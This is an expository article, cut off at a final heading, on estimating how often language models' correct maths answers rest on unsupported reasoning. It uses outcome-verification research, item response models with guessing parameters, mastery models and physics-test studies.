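# Estimating how often correct AI answers rest on lucky guesses: guessing models and person-fit indices

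## Correct answers that the reasoning does not support

A spurious success is a correct final answer whose written reasoning does not validly support it. Pupils produce them in exams, and language models produce them on maths problems. They go unnoticed when someone marks the answer but nobody reads the working. Educational testing has two statistical tools for this problem. Item response models with a guessing parameter describe how often test takers of low ability still get a question right, and person-fit indices flag test takers whose pattern of right and wrong answers looks improbable. Researchers could use both to estimate how many of a language model's correct answers are spurious, though it is not obvious that either measures the right thing.

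### Why only the answer gets checked

A reasoning model given a maths problem writes out its working, called the trace, and then states a final answer. One complete attempt is a rollout. The model picks its words partly at random, so two rollouts on the same question can differ in both trace and answer. A rollout can also start from a partial trace, which the model then continues.

Outcome verification checks only whether the final answer matches a reference answer. For many maths problems, a program extracts the last number or expression and compares it with the reference. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as simple but brittle, because a model can solve the problem but write the answer in a format the program doesn't recognise. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* that the method is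 also efficient, cheap to run and fully automatic, and that most mathematics benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) rely on it.

Reading traces costs far more. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) paid people to find the first major mistake in solutions to grade-school word problems, and had labels for 1,560 solutions after cleaning the data. In the same experiments, training on final answers alone gave nearly the same rate of wrong answers as training on human-written solutions (23.5% against 22.3%). Paying for the labels therefore seems a poor deal if only right answers matter. But an automatic answer check can easily throw out a wrong trace only if its answer is also wrong, so wrong traces with right answers get through.

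Correct answers are used both to score models on benchmarks and to train them. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, warn that ignoring the reasoning can inflate benchmark scores. Correct answers are also the training signal in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which is now a standard part of training according to Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. The model typically produces a group of rollouts on one question. Each earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the reference answer and 0 if it doesn't, so a spurious success earns the same reward as a sound solution. Training then makes the rollouts that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

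A better answer checker does not solve this problem. Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues (2026) note in *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* that even a perfect verifier gives a dubious reward when the model guesses correctly from an inconclusive trace, because it checks only the answer. The solution is to check the argument itself. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark of open conjectures, models must write proofs in the formal language Lean, and a proof that the computer accepts is definitive. Most questions that people ask models do not come in a form that can be checked this way.

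### Cancelling the sixes

Suppose a test asks for 16/64 in lowest terms, and a pupil strikes out the 6 on the top and the 6 on the bottom and writes 1/4. The answer is correct even though the method is invalid. Striking out the 3s in 13/39 gives 1/9, but the correct answer is 1/3.

There are 360 fractions below 1 that have two nonzero digits on top and two underneath, with the last digit of the numerator equal to the first digit of the denominator. Striking out the shared digit gives the right value for only four of them: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. The pupil was lucky, because the rule works about once in 90 tries. But it always works on 16/64, so retesting the pupil on that question would never reveal that the rule is wrong.

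Language models also reach correct answers that their reasoning does not support. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, describe a problem in which a point goes through the same three steps six times: reflect it in the x-axis, move it up by 2, and reflect it in the y-axis. The problem gives the end point, (−7, −1), and asks for the starting point. The model counted each step as a whole round, so it undid only two rounds instead of six. Its answer was still correct because every two rounds return the point to where it began, but nothing in the trace referred to this repetition.

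### How bad reasoning gets to a good answer

The simplest way to get a correct answer without supporting reasoning is to guess blindly, with no information about which option is right. With k equally likely options, a blind guess succeeds 1/k of the time, a rate called the chance floor. The floor is one in four on a four-option question. On the AIME, an American maths competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, it is one in a thousand, so blind guessing can't explain many correct answers there. But many guesses are not blind. A trace that rules out two wrong options out of four and then guesses between the other two will be right half the time, though its reasoning still doesn't establish the answer.

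A recalled answer is one that the model can produce without the derivation, for instance because the question and its answer were in the training data. Mang and colleagues looked for recalled answers by making a small model answer without any working and collecting its 64 most likely answers. Depending on the benchmark, these included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of problems. On AIME questions, 64 different whole numbers drawn at random from the range of possible answers would include the correct one 6.4% of the time, so the model was clearly not guessing blindly. It is less clear that it was remembering the answers. For a question whose answer is 809, the list also included 807, 808 and 810, which looks at least as much like estimation as memory.

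A trace can also reach the correct answer when its errors cancel out or do not matter, as with the struck-out sixes, or when an unproved assumption happens to be true. For example, a trace may treat the largest triangle in a problem as equilateral without saying why, and the triangle may in fact be equilateral.

Mang and colleagues sorted such cases more finely. They took 680 solutions from a small model trained on outcome rewards. A larger model drafted a list of failure types, and four annotators checked and classified the solutions by hand. Their six categories fit the four kinds as follows.

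| Category in Mang and colleagues | Their example | Count | Kind of spurious success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miracle steps | After confused working, the trace suddenly gives x = 1003 | 21 | Recalled answer or guess |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 | 22 | Errors that cancel |
| Outcome irrelevance | Finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value | 15 | Error that does not matter |
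| Neglected operational preconditions | Divides by x without checking that x is not 0; the solution is x = 2 | 34 | Unproved assumption that holds |
| Unverified assumptions | Takes the triangle to be equilateral | 18 | Unproved assumption that holds |
| Inductive overgeneralization | Tests n = 1, 2, 3 and concludes that n² + n is always even | 21 | Unproved assumption that holds |

The table has no separate row for blind guesses, so any that occurred are probably counted as miracle steps. Recall also seems most likely in that category. The correct answer was among the 64 candidates for 83% of the miracle-step problems and 63% of the others, though Mang and colleagues call this link correlational. The categories also overlap. In one solution, the model tried two pairs of functions that failed, wrote down the correct pair without deriving it, checked it only for n = 1, and then made an algebra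 error that did not affect the answer.

Unproved assumptions account for 73 of the 131 counts, and readers will disagree most about this kind of flaw. For example, dividing by x without addressing the case x = 0 is a fault in an exam, but working mathematicians do it habitually. The measured rate of spurious successes will therefore depend a good deal on how strict the reader is, and published definitions differ. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, count any correct rollout with at least one logically invalid step. Wang and colleagues let their annotators overlook minor errors that don't affect the answer. *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026) uses a grading scheme that separates flaws the solution depends on from the rest.

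On the reflection problem, a second model, trained with rewards for its reasoning, proved that two rounds restore every point, gave the right answer, and then miscopied a coordinate in an unnecessary check. That rollout is flawed under the rule in Ding and colleagues, but it is not a spurious success as defined here, because the argument was complete before the error.

Even a sound trace may have had little effect on the answer. Yu and colleagues cut traces short at successive points and measured how likely the model already was to give its eventual answer. After a small model was trained on outcome rewards, its score for how much the answer depended on the trace was close to zero on 18 of 40 puzzle tasks. The term "spurious" refers only to whether the trace supports the answer, not to whether it produced the answer.

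### The spurious share

The spurious share is the fraction of correct answers that are spurious successes. Three quantities determine it. Let q be the probability that a rollout's reasoning is sound, α the probability of a correct answer after sound reasoning, and β the probability of a correct answer after unsound reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, use the same ingredients to write the average reward on a question, which is simply its accuracy:

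accuracy = qα + (1 − q)β

The first term is the sound successes and the second is the spurious ones. Dividing the second by the total gives

spurious share = (1 − q)β / [qα + (1 − q)β]

For example, suppose a model produces 1,000 rollouts on a four-option question, with q = 0.6, α = 1 and β = 0.25. All 600 sound rollouts succeed, and 100 of the 400 unsound ones succeed by luck. So 100 of the 700 correct answers, or about 14%, are spurious.

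Outcome verification shows only the 700. Plenty of other values would have produced the same number:

| q | α | β | Accuracy | Spurious share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1 | 0 | 70% | 0% |
| 0.60 | 1 | 0.25 | 70% | 14% |
| 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.325 | 70% | 19% |
| 0.40 | 1 | 0.50 | 70% | 43% |
| 0 | any | 0.70 | 70% | 100% |

An accuracy of 70% is compatible with any spurious share, because there is one equation with three unknowns. More rollouts only make the accuracy estimate more precise. Estimating the spurious share requires either outside information about two of the unknowns or reading some traces.

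Setting α to 1 and β to the chance floor supplies that information through two shaky assumptions. Sound reasoning can fail the check because of formatting or a wrong reference answer, which puts α below 1. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, ranked benchmark questions by how suspicious their response patterns looked, and about 95% of the top 200 had wrong reference answers. Recall and half-right arguments raise β above the chance floor, while a tempting wrong option can lower it below that floor.

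Wen and colleagues use the formula to show that if α is greater than β, sound rollouts on average earn more than the group's mean reward and unsound ones earn less, so training on outcomes favours sound reasoning overall. Training still reinforces individual correct answers reached by unsound reasoning, and the advantage of sound reasoning shrinks as β approaches α. In simplifying 16/64, for example, striking out the 6s gives the correct answer, 1/4, as reliably as sound reasoning does, so α equals β and training on outcomes does not discourage the unsound method.

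### A benchmark, a question, a trace

"How often are correct answers spurious?" can mean three things, and a method that handles one may be useless for another.

The question of whether reasoning supports a correct answer can be asked about a whole benchmark, one question over many rollouts, or a single trace. Wang and colleagues work at the benchmark level, and their false positive rate is the share of correct answers that have flawed reasoning. At the question level, Mang and colleagues picked out 32 questions that their model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, and every one of those correct answers was spurious. The single trace is what matters to someone deciding whether to trust a solution or reward it in training.

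The spurious share of correct answers can differ widely between individual questions and the whole benchmark. Suppose a benchmark has one easy question with q = 0.9 and one hard question with q = 0.1, and that α = 1 and β = 0.25 for both. A thousand rollouts on the easy question give 925 correct answers, of which 25 are spurious, or just under 3%. A thousand rollouts on the hard question give 325 correct answers, of which 225 are spurious, or 69%. Over the benchmark, the share is 250 out of 1,250, or 20%, which is far from the share for either question. For a given correct trace on the hard question, 69% is a reasonable estimate of the chance that the answer is spurious before anyone reads the trace, but it is no longer relevant once someone has.

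### Ability, difficulty and the response matrix

The tools from educational testing start from a response matrix, a table in which each row is a respondent, each column is a question (testers say "item"), and each cell records whether that respondent answered that question correctly. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) treats models as the respondents, benchmark questions as the items, and correctness as the response. Land and Bikel collected such a matrix for 114 models and 20,986 questions. The cells can also hold success rates over repeated attempts, as in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), where each model tried most kinds of question up to 32 times.

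Ability is how good a respondent is overall at the sort of question on the test, and difficulty is how much ability a question takes. Neither can be observed directly, so each has to be estimated from the matrix with the help of the other. Sun and colleagues explain that judging difficulty requires knowing which respondents failed a question as well as how many. If half of a weak group misses one question and half of a strong group misses another, the second question is harder.

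Here is a small matrix, with 1 for a correct answer.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Model B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Model C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Model D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Model D's correct answer on Q5 stands out because D has the lowest total and missed three questions that most of the others got right, yet it solved one that B and C got wrong. Luck would explain this, but so would a training set that contained Q5 or a real strength in Q5's topic. Model A also solved Q5, possibly by striking out the sixes, but a lucky 1 in A's row can't be distinguished from the other 1s.

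## The guessing parameter and what it implies about a correct answer

### The correction for guessing

Testers adjusted multiple-choice scores for lucky guesses long before they had item response models. The adjustment assumes that a test taker either knows the answer to a question or guesses blindly. Let r be the fraction of questions the test taker knows, g the chance that a guess succeeds, and p the fraction answered correctly. Every known question comes out right, and so does a fraction g of the others:

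p = r + (1 − r)g

Solving for r gives the correction for guessing:

r = (p − g) / (1 − g)

A pupil who gets 70 out of 100 four-option questions right has p = 0.7 and g = 0.25, so r = 0.6. The share of correct answers that were guesses is then 14%, as in the earlier example of 1,000 rollouts.

The correction's weak point is its assumption that people either know the answer or guess blindly. Suppose a pupil can rule out two options on every question but never knows which of the other two is right. The pupil will get about 50 out of 100, and the correction gives r = 1/3, which implies 33 known answers when the true number is zero. The estimate can also be too low. If a pupil keeps falling for a tempting wrong option and gets only 20 right, r is negative.

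The correction also gives every correct answer the same 14% chance of being a guess, whether the question is the easiest on the test or the hardest. Item response models remove this second limitation but mostly keep the first.

### Adding a floor to the curve

An item response model gives the probability P of a correct answer as a function of the respondent's ability, θ. The simplest one uses the logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes one half at x = 0. In the one-parameter model,

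P = σ(θ − b)

where b is the question's difficulty, measured on the same scale as ability. A respondent whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. One unit above it the chance is 73%, and two units below it 12%. The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. Analysts usually set the average ability to 0 and the standard deviation to 1.

The two-parameter model adds a discrimination parameter, a, which sets how steeply the curve rises:

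P = σ(a(θ − b))

With a = 1.5, a respondent two units below the question's difficulty has a lower chance of answering correctly, 5%. With a = 0.5, the chance is 27%, so the question separates strong respondents from weak ones less well.

Both curves fall to zero as ability falls, which means that nobody gets a hopelessly difficult question right by luck. That may hold when nothing is at stake for the test takers, as van der Linden notes in *Unidimensional Logistic Response Models*, but some analysts use the two-parameter model where it clearly does not. The three-parameter model, which Allan Birnbaum introduced in 1968, gives the curve a floor:

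P = c + (1 − c)σ(a(θ − b))

The floor, c, is the guessing parameter. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025) describes it as the probability of a correct answer from someone for whom the question is much too difficult. Expanding the formula gives P = σ + (1 − σ)c, where σ is short for the logistic term. This is the equation behind the correction for guessing, with σ in place of r and c in place of g, except that the "known" fraction now varies with the respondent and the question. *Comment on 3PL IRT Adjustment for Guessing* (Chiu and Camilli, 2013) drew attention to this built-in adjustment.

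A four-parameter model also replaces the curve's upper limit of 1 with a value d, because able respondents sometimes miss questions through inattention or lack of time (*Parameter estimation in generalised logistic model with application to DIF detection*, 2023). In the accuracy formula for rollouts, d corresponds to α, the probability of a correct answer after sound reasoning. Van der Linden writes that the four-parameter model "just has not made it", but *On the Identifiability of 3- and 4-Parameter Item Response Theory Models* (Noventa, Ye and colleagues, 2024) reports renewed interest in it. Land and Bikel used the model to find wrong reference answers, since the fitted d is low when even the strongest language models rarely match the reference.

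### How likely was a correct answer to be a guess?

The usual account of the three-parameter model has the respondent work first. San Martín, Rolin and Castro (2013), in *Identification of the 1PL Model with Guessing Parameter*, spell it out: the respondent knows the answer with probability σ, and a respondent who doesn't know it guesses and is right with probability c. Correct answers therefore consist of a part σ that came from knowing and a part (1 − σ)c that came from guessing. The probability that a particular correct answer was a guess is the second part divided by the total:

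c(1 − σ) / P

This is the spurious share formula with q = σ, α = 1 and β = c.

The same curve also results if a fraction c of answers succeed by guessing, whatever the respondent knows, and knowledge matters only for the rest. Then P = c + (1 − c)σ, which is the usual form of the three-parameter formula. But the part due to guessing is now all of c, so the probability that a correct answer was a guess is c/P.

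For a question with a = 1.5, b = 1 and c = 0.2, the two accounts compare as follows.

| Ability θ | σ | P | Guesses among correct answers, working first | Guesses among correct answers, guessing first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 80% | 84% |
| 0 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 47% | 58% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 17% | 33% |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 4% | 23% |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 1% | 21% |

The two accounts imply nearly the same share of guesses among weak respondents' correct answers, but for strong respondents, one implies that one correct answer in a hundred was a guess and the other implies one in five.

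If 1,000 respondents at θ = 1 each work on the problem and also hold a lottery ticket that gives the right answer one time in five, the work succeeds for 500 of them and the ticket for 200. Both succeed for 100, so 600 people answer correctly. The working-first account counts 100 guesses, from the people whose work failed but whose ticket won, while the guessing-first account counts all 200 winning tickets. The gap comes from the 100 people who would have been right either way. The response matrix can't show which account is right because it contains only 600 ones and 400 zeros.

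For people taking exams, working on a question first is much more believable than guessing first. San Martín, del Pino and De Boeck (2005), in *IRT Models for Ability-based Guessing*, consider two versions of guessing first and find neither appealing. In one, the respondent guesses and starts working only if the guess is wrong, which would require knowing that it was wrong. In the other, the respondent guesses with probability c, and the guess is always right.

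The second version is strange for a pupil but natural for a language model that recalls an answer. In that case, many of a strong model's correct answers don't come from sound reasoning, even on questions it can solve. Guessing first makes β, the chance of a right answer despite unsound reasoning, rise with ability. In the example, β rises from 21% at θ = −1 to 84% at θ = 3, whereas it stays at 20% if the model works first.

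The true figure could be higher than in either column. Both accounts treat the σ part as sound, but σ is only the part of the curve that rises with ability. If able respondents are more likely to know a shortcut, such as testing n = 1, 2 and 3 and assuming that the pattern continues, correct answers from the shortcut would raise the curve just as real knowledge would, and the model would wrongly count them as knowledge.

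### Where the estimate of c comes from

Estimation software searches for the abilities and question parameters that make the observed response matrix most probable. The evidence about c comes mainly from respondents far too weak for the question, because a correct answer from anyone else may well come from knowledge.

The number of such respondents depends on the question. On the question in the table above, everyone below θ = −1 has less than a 5% chance of knowing the answer. In a sample of 2,000 people whose abilities follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, about 317 fall below that level, which is enough to estimate a success rate of 20% with a standard error of about two percentage points. On an easier question with b = −2 and the same slope, only people below θ = −4 have less than a 5% chance of knowing the answer, and a sample of 2,000 will almost certainly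 include none of them.

San Martín, del Pino and De Boeck found this problem in data from Chile's national school tests when they fitted a guessing model to two samples of 2,000 pupils from the same group of schools. For one easy reading question, the estimated chance that a pupil of average ability who didn't know the answer would guess it correctly was almost zero in the first sample and 53% in the second. Yet the estimated chance that an average pupil would get the question right was similar in both, at 92% and 90%. If the pupil guesses only after failing to work out the answer, guesses make up practically none of the correct answers under the first fit and 13% under the second.

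The fits went badly wrong for only 3 of the 85 questions on the reading and mathematics tests, and for the others the guessing estimates correlated at 0.90 or higher between samples. But their model gives all questions the same slope. When slopes also vary, a slightly different slope can offset a slightly higher floor, and quite different combinations of a, b and c can produce similar curves over the respondents' range of abilities. Noventa and colleagues review several decades of complaints about this, including a warning from 1982 that estimating c can "wreak havoc" with the difficulty estimates. Van der Linden, however, flatly rejects the claim that c is generally hard to estimate.

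Even testing whether c is above zero takes some care. *Comparing the Two- and Three-Parameter Logistic Models via Likelihood Ratio Tests* (2015) points out that the usual likelihood-ratio test between the two models is invalid here, because c = 0 is at the edge of the permitted range.

Analysts can handle a shortage of weak respondents in several ways. They can fix c at 1/k for a question with k options, as Land and Bikel did in the first stage of their fit to language models. They can also estimate one value of c for the whole test, or estimate c for each question with a prior, a starting distribution that pulls the estimate towards plausible values.

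A prior can determine an estimate almost entirely without anyone noticing. Suppose the prior counts as much as 20 imaginary respondents, 5 of whom guess correctly. If 317 real respondents are informative and 63 of them are right, the combined estimate is 20%, almost exactly what the data show. If only three are informative and one is right, the estimate is 26%, which comes mostly from the analyst's prior of 25% but could be mistaken for a measurement.

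Fixing c at 1/k assumes that guesses are blind, but the estimates suggest that they often aren't. According to van der Linden, estimated values are typically slightly below 1/k. San Martín, del Pino and De Boeck attribute estimates below 1/k to tempting wrong options, and estimates above it to respondents ruling some options out. Van der Linden adds that c is the probability of a successful guess only as a metaphor, because strictly it is just the height of the curve's lower end.

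Benjamin Wright, a leading advocate of the one-parameter model, had a more basic objection. Item response theory is attractive largely because a question's parameters aren't supposed to depend on who takes the test. Wright (1988), in *Some Comments About Guessing*, argued that c can't meet this standard because people differ in how much they guess. The floor for the same four-option question is 25% if all the weak respondents guess, but about 6% if only a quarter of them guess and the others leave it blank. In *A Critique of 3-PL IRT Estimation* (1995), Wright complained that the three-parameter model applies a guessing parameter to everyone, whether they guess or not. Wright preferred to leave c out and look for the individual respondents with improbable right answers.

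### Different parameters, identical data

In some cases, even unlimited data would not determine the guessing parameter, c. Statisticians call a parameter identifiable if different values of it always predict different data. Maris and Bechger (2009), in *On interpreting the model parameters for the three parameter logistic model*, showed that c is not identifiable when all questions have the same slope.

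The reason is easiest to see with a = 1. Write t for e^θ and u for e^b. The three-parameter formula then becomes

P = (t + cu) / (t + u)

Now add 1 to every respondent's t, and subtract 1 from both u and cu for every question. The top and bottom of the fraction stay the same, so every probability stays the same. But the abilities, the difficulties and the guessing parameters have all changed. Here is one respondent answering two questions, before and after the change:

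| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Respondent's t | 1 | 2 |
| Question A: u | 4 | 3 |
| Question A: c | 0.25 | 0 |
| Question A: probability correct | 40% | 40% |
| Question A: guesses among correct answers | 50% | 0% |
| Question B: u | 8 | 7 |
| Question B: c | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Question B: probability correct | 33% | 33% |
| Question B: guesses among correct answers | 67% | 33% |

In both of the table's descriptions, respondents work first and guess only when stuck. Even so, half of the correct answers to question A are guesses in one description and none are in the other, and no response matrix could provide evidence for one description over the other.

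Maris and Bechger illustrate the consequences with two imaginary analysts. An earlier analysis of a test, using the one-parameter model and a normal distribution of ability, predicted more very low scores than occurred. George thinks the weakest students never took the test, so he keeps the model without guessing and cuts off the lower end of the ability distribution. Frederick thinks weak students took the test and guessed, so he adds guessing parameters and keeps the normal distribution. Both get a perfect fit. The two models are mathematically equivalent, so the data cannot show whether anybody guessed.

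Including a question that nobody can get right by guessing can help identify the parameters. San Martín, Rolin and Castro studied the model with equal slopes and proved that fixing one question's c at zero is basically enough to determine the other question parameters, if the abilities come from a distribution of known shape. An open-ended question might work, though a language model would also have to be unable to answer it from memory. San Martín, Rolin and Castro also warn that Bayesian software will still produce an estimate for a parameter that is not identifiable, even though the data contain no information about it beyond the information they contain about other parameters.

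Real questions rarely have exactly equal slopes, so it matters whether the full three-parameter model has the same defect. Noventa and colleagues recount that the version treating each respondent's ability as a separate unknown is identifiable, apart from the arbitrary zero and unit of the scale, as long as there are four respondents with different abilities and two questions with different slopes. San Martín, González and Tuerlinckx (2014) had published a proof in *On the Unidentifiability of the Fixed-Effects 3PL Model* that this version is not identifiable, and Wu corrected that result in 2016.

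Nearly any real test meets those conditions, so the strong claim that c has no empirical meaning in the three-parameter model is wrong. But when the slopes are nearly equal, the fit is close to the case where c is undetermined, and Maris and Bechger expect the best estimate to be hard to find. Analysts usually prefer the version of the model that draws abilities from an assumed distribution, and Noventa and colleagues know of no identifiability result for it. Van der Linden is less concerned about that version because standard methods have consistently recovered the known parameters in simulations.

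Knowing c exactly would still not show whether respondents work first or guess first, because both accounts use the same c. Better data might show this, and Maris and Bechger suggest letting respondents say when they don't know the answer. If people work first and use the option honestly, the success rate at θ = 1 in the earlier example should drop from 60% to 50%, because the 10% who would have guessed correctly now decline to answer. If the apparent luck is really recall, those respondents think they know the answer, and the rate should stay at 60%.

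### Guesses that depend on ability

The three-parameter model gives everyone who doesn't know the answer the same chance of guessing it. San Martín, del Pino and De Boeck replaced this constant with one that can vary with ability:

P = σ(θ − b) + [1 − σ(θ − b)] σ(αθ + γ)

The last factor is the chance that a guess succeeds. Here α is the weight of ability in guessing, which is different from the α in the accuracy formula, and γ sets the chance for a respondent of average ability. If α is positive, more able respondents are more likely to guess correctly, and if α = 0, ability doesn't help and the factor is an ordinary guessing parameter.

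San Martín, del Pino and De Boeck fitted the model to 2001 test results from Chilean 10th graders. The tests had 37 reading comprehension questions and 48 mathematics questions, each with four options. For each subject, they drew four samples of 2,000 pupils. In reading, α was clearly above zero in all four samples, at about 0.2. In mathematics, it was significant in only one sample, at just 0.087. Pupils did guess in mathematics, since a model without guessing fitted worse, but ability hardly helped them guess correctly. The researchers think partial knowledge is more useful in reading, where an answer can be more or less right, than in mathematics.

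Suppose α is 0.228, one of the values the researchers regard as realistic, and a pupil of average ability has a 25% chance of guessing correctly. The chance is then 17% for a pupil at θ = −2 and 34% for one at θ = 2. The model becomes implausible at extremely low ability, where it predicts that pupils almost never guess right. The researchers suggest that the model may be only approximate there, or that very weak pupils fall for the wrong options more often as ability decreases.

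A correct answer reached by ruling out some options and guessing among the rest is still a spurious success, so when α is positive, able respondents have more spurious successes than a constant c would imply. For a question of difficulty 0, guesses account for 4.5% of correct answers at θ = 2, compared with 3.3% under a constant c. The difference is small because respondents at that level rarely need to guess.

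The original model gives every question the same slope. *A Two-Parameter IRT Model With Ability-Based Guessing* (2025) extends it to let slopes vary between questions. The Nedelsky model, which San Martín, del Pino and De Boeck also discuss, uses the wrong answers as well as the right ones. In it, the respondent first rejects some options and then picks at random from the rest. Fitting it requires knowing which option each respondent chose, which a matrix of ones and zeros doesn't record.

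### Guess parameters in models of mastery

Some educational models drop the continuous ability scale and ask whether a respondent has mastered particular skills. One of them is DINA, short for "deterministic inputs, noisy and-gate". Each question requires a set of skills. A respondent who has all of them answers correctly unless a slip occurs, with probability s. A respondent who lacks any of them answers correctly only by guessing, with probability g. If a fraction m of respondents have all the required skills,

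P = m(1 − s) + (1 − m)g

This is the accuracy formula with m in place of q, 1 − s in place of α and g in place of β, so the share of correct answers that come from guessing is (1 − m)g/P.

DINA defines a guess as a correct answer from someone who lacks the skills, so the question of whether people work first or guess first doesn't arise. Its g covers every route to the right answer that doesn't need the skills, including recall and errors that cancel out as well as blind luck. This makes g closer than c to what we need for estimating a spurious share, provided that people who have the skills use them.

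Even under the broader definition, g is hard to estimate. Noventa and colleagues analyse a related model with the same two kinds of error, in which a respondent's state is the set of questions they have mastered. They show that if every combination of mastered questions is possible, an analyst can lower a question's guess parameter and count more respondents as having mastered it without changing the probability of any pattern of answers. For instance, if no one slips, 60% mastery with a guess rate of 0.25 is equivalent to 70% mastery with no guessing. DINA limits this freedom by making several questions depend on the same skills, so the accuracy of its estimates depends on the accuracy of the list of skills each question requires.

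Bayesian knowledge tracing, a model used in tutoring software, follows one pupil's mastery of one skill over a series of questions. Its guess and slip parameters mean the same as in DINA, and it adds a probability that the pupil learns the skill between questions. After each answer, the software updates its estimate that the pupil has mastered the skill. Suppose the estimate starts at 30%, with a slip rate of 0.1 and a guess rate of 0.2. A correct answer raises it to 0.27/(0.27 + 0.14), or 66%, so the chance that the answer was a guess is 34%. If the pupil learns nothing between questions, a second correct answer raises the estimate to 90%, and the chance that this second answer was a guess is 10%.

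The second correct answer is such strong evidence because the model assumes that a pupil without the skill has to get lucky again on each question. A wrong method that happens to work on a particular kind of question breaks that assumption. If the pupil has to simplify 16/64 and then 26/65, striking out the sixes gives the right answer both times, and the software reports 90% mastery of simplifying fractions.

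## What educational tests show about the guessing parameter

Researchers have studied how students reach their answers on one widely used physics test by interviewing them and by splitting questions into smaller ones. Others have fitted the three-parameter model to the same test, so we can compare the guessing parameter, c, with what students apparently did.

### A car pushing a truck

The Force Concept Inventory (FCI) has 30 questions on Newtonian mechanics, each with five options, and students can answer them without equations. Its designers built the wrong options from common misconceptions about motion. In question 16, a car pushes a truck at constant speed, and the student compares the forces they exert on each other. The forces are equal by Newton's third law, which holds at any speed. But many students choose the right option because they think the forces must balance when the speed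 is constant. That misapplies Newton's first law, which concerns the forces on a single object.

Wang and Bao (2010), in *Analyzing Force Concept Inventory with Item Response Theory*, fitted the three-parameter model to the answers of 2,802 Ohio State University students who took the FCI in the second week of a mechanics course. Question 16 asks about a car and truck moving at constant speed, and 70% of students answered it correctly. Only 34% were right on question 15, which asks about the same car and truck while they are speeding up. Newton's third law gives the same answer to both questions, but the argument from constant speed doesn't work for question 15.

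So at least 36% of the students got question 16 right and question 15 wrong, and they gave at least 51% of the correct answers to question 16. A few may have understood the third law and slipped on question 15, but probably not most. The fitted c for question 16 is 34%. If students work first and guess only when stuck, this value implies that 22% of the correct answers were guesses, less than half of what the comparison with question 15 suggests.

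### Splitting a question into parts

Yasuda and Taniguchi (2017), in *Validating the Force Concept Inventory with Sub-Questions*, tested understanding more directly. In question 7 of the FCI, a ball swings in a horizontal circle on a string, the string breaks, and the student picks the path the ball then takes. They asked separate sub-questions about the directions of the force, acceleration and velocity just after the break, and assumed that a student who got all of these right understood the physics. If a student got the original question right but missed any sub-question, they counted a false positive, their term for a spurious success.

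Researchers surveyed 524 students at four Japanese universities in 2013. In earlier interviews, some students had answered questions 6, 7 and 16 correctly but with wrong reasoning, so the researchers wrote sub-questions for those three. They added question 5, about the forces on a ball moving through a passage, as a comparison because they had found no correct answers with wrong reasoning to it in the interviews.

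For each question, they calculated what fraction of the students who had missed at least one sub-question still got the original question right. This fraction is β in the accuracy formula, the probability of a correct answer after unsound reasoning. If c measures guessing, as the three-parameter model assumes, β and c should be about equal.

| FCI question | c (Ohio State) | Correct without understanding, topic not yet studied (Japan) | Correct without understanding, topic studied (Japan) |
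|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8% | 11% | 8% |
| 6 | 23% | 58% | 65% |
| 7 | 24% | 35% | 61% |
| 16 | 34% | 13% | 52% |

The agreement on question 5 is very good. On the other three questions, students who had studied the topic but failed the sub-questions were right 1.5 to 3 times as often as c predicts. The sampling margins in the last column, five to seven percentage points, are too small to explain this. An earlier survey of 111 students gave similar figures for those who had studied the topic, 71% on question 7 and 50% on question 16.

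Part of the gap could come from differences between the two samples in country, language and course, and part from poor estimates of c. On the fitted curves, about 1,700 of the Ohio State students had less than a 5% chance of knowing the answer to question 5, which was enough to estimate its c well. About 40 students had so low a chance on question 16, and the expected number for questions 6 and 7 is below one. The values of 23% and 24% are therefore extrapolations.

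Question 16 shows a problem that better estimation wouldn't solve. Among students who failed the sub-questions, those who had not studied the topic did worse than the 20% expected from blind guessing, presumably because they found a wrong option plausible. Those who had studied it were right 52% of the time. They may have learned just enough mechanics to misapply the first law, or remembered the answer to a similar question, which Yasuda and Taniguchi also consider possible. Either way, β can rise as students learn more physics, while c describes only the weakest students. In the three-parameter model, the additional spurious successes then count as knowledge. But the two groups were different students, so the survey doesn't prove that teaching caused the rise.

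Model-fit checks would not have revealed any of this. Wang and Bao calculated a misfit statistic for each of the 30 questions and found them all acceptable. Question 6, where students without understanding did best, had the lowest misfit on the test. Only question 16 had an estimated c above 30%, which Wang and Bao treat as the top of the typical range, so c could have served as a warning for that question but not for questions 6 and 7.

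### Students who score 15 out of 30

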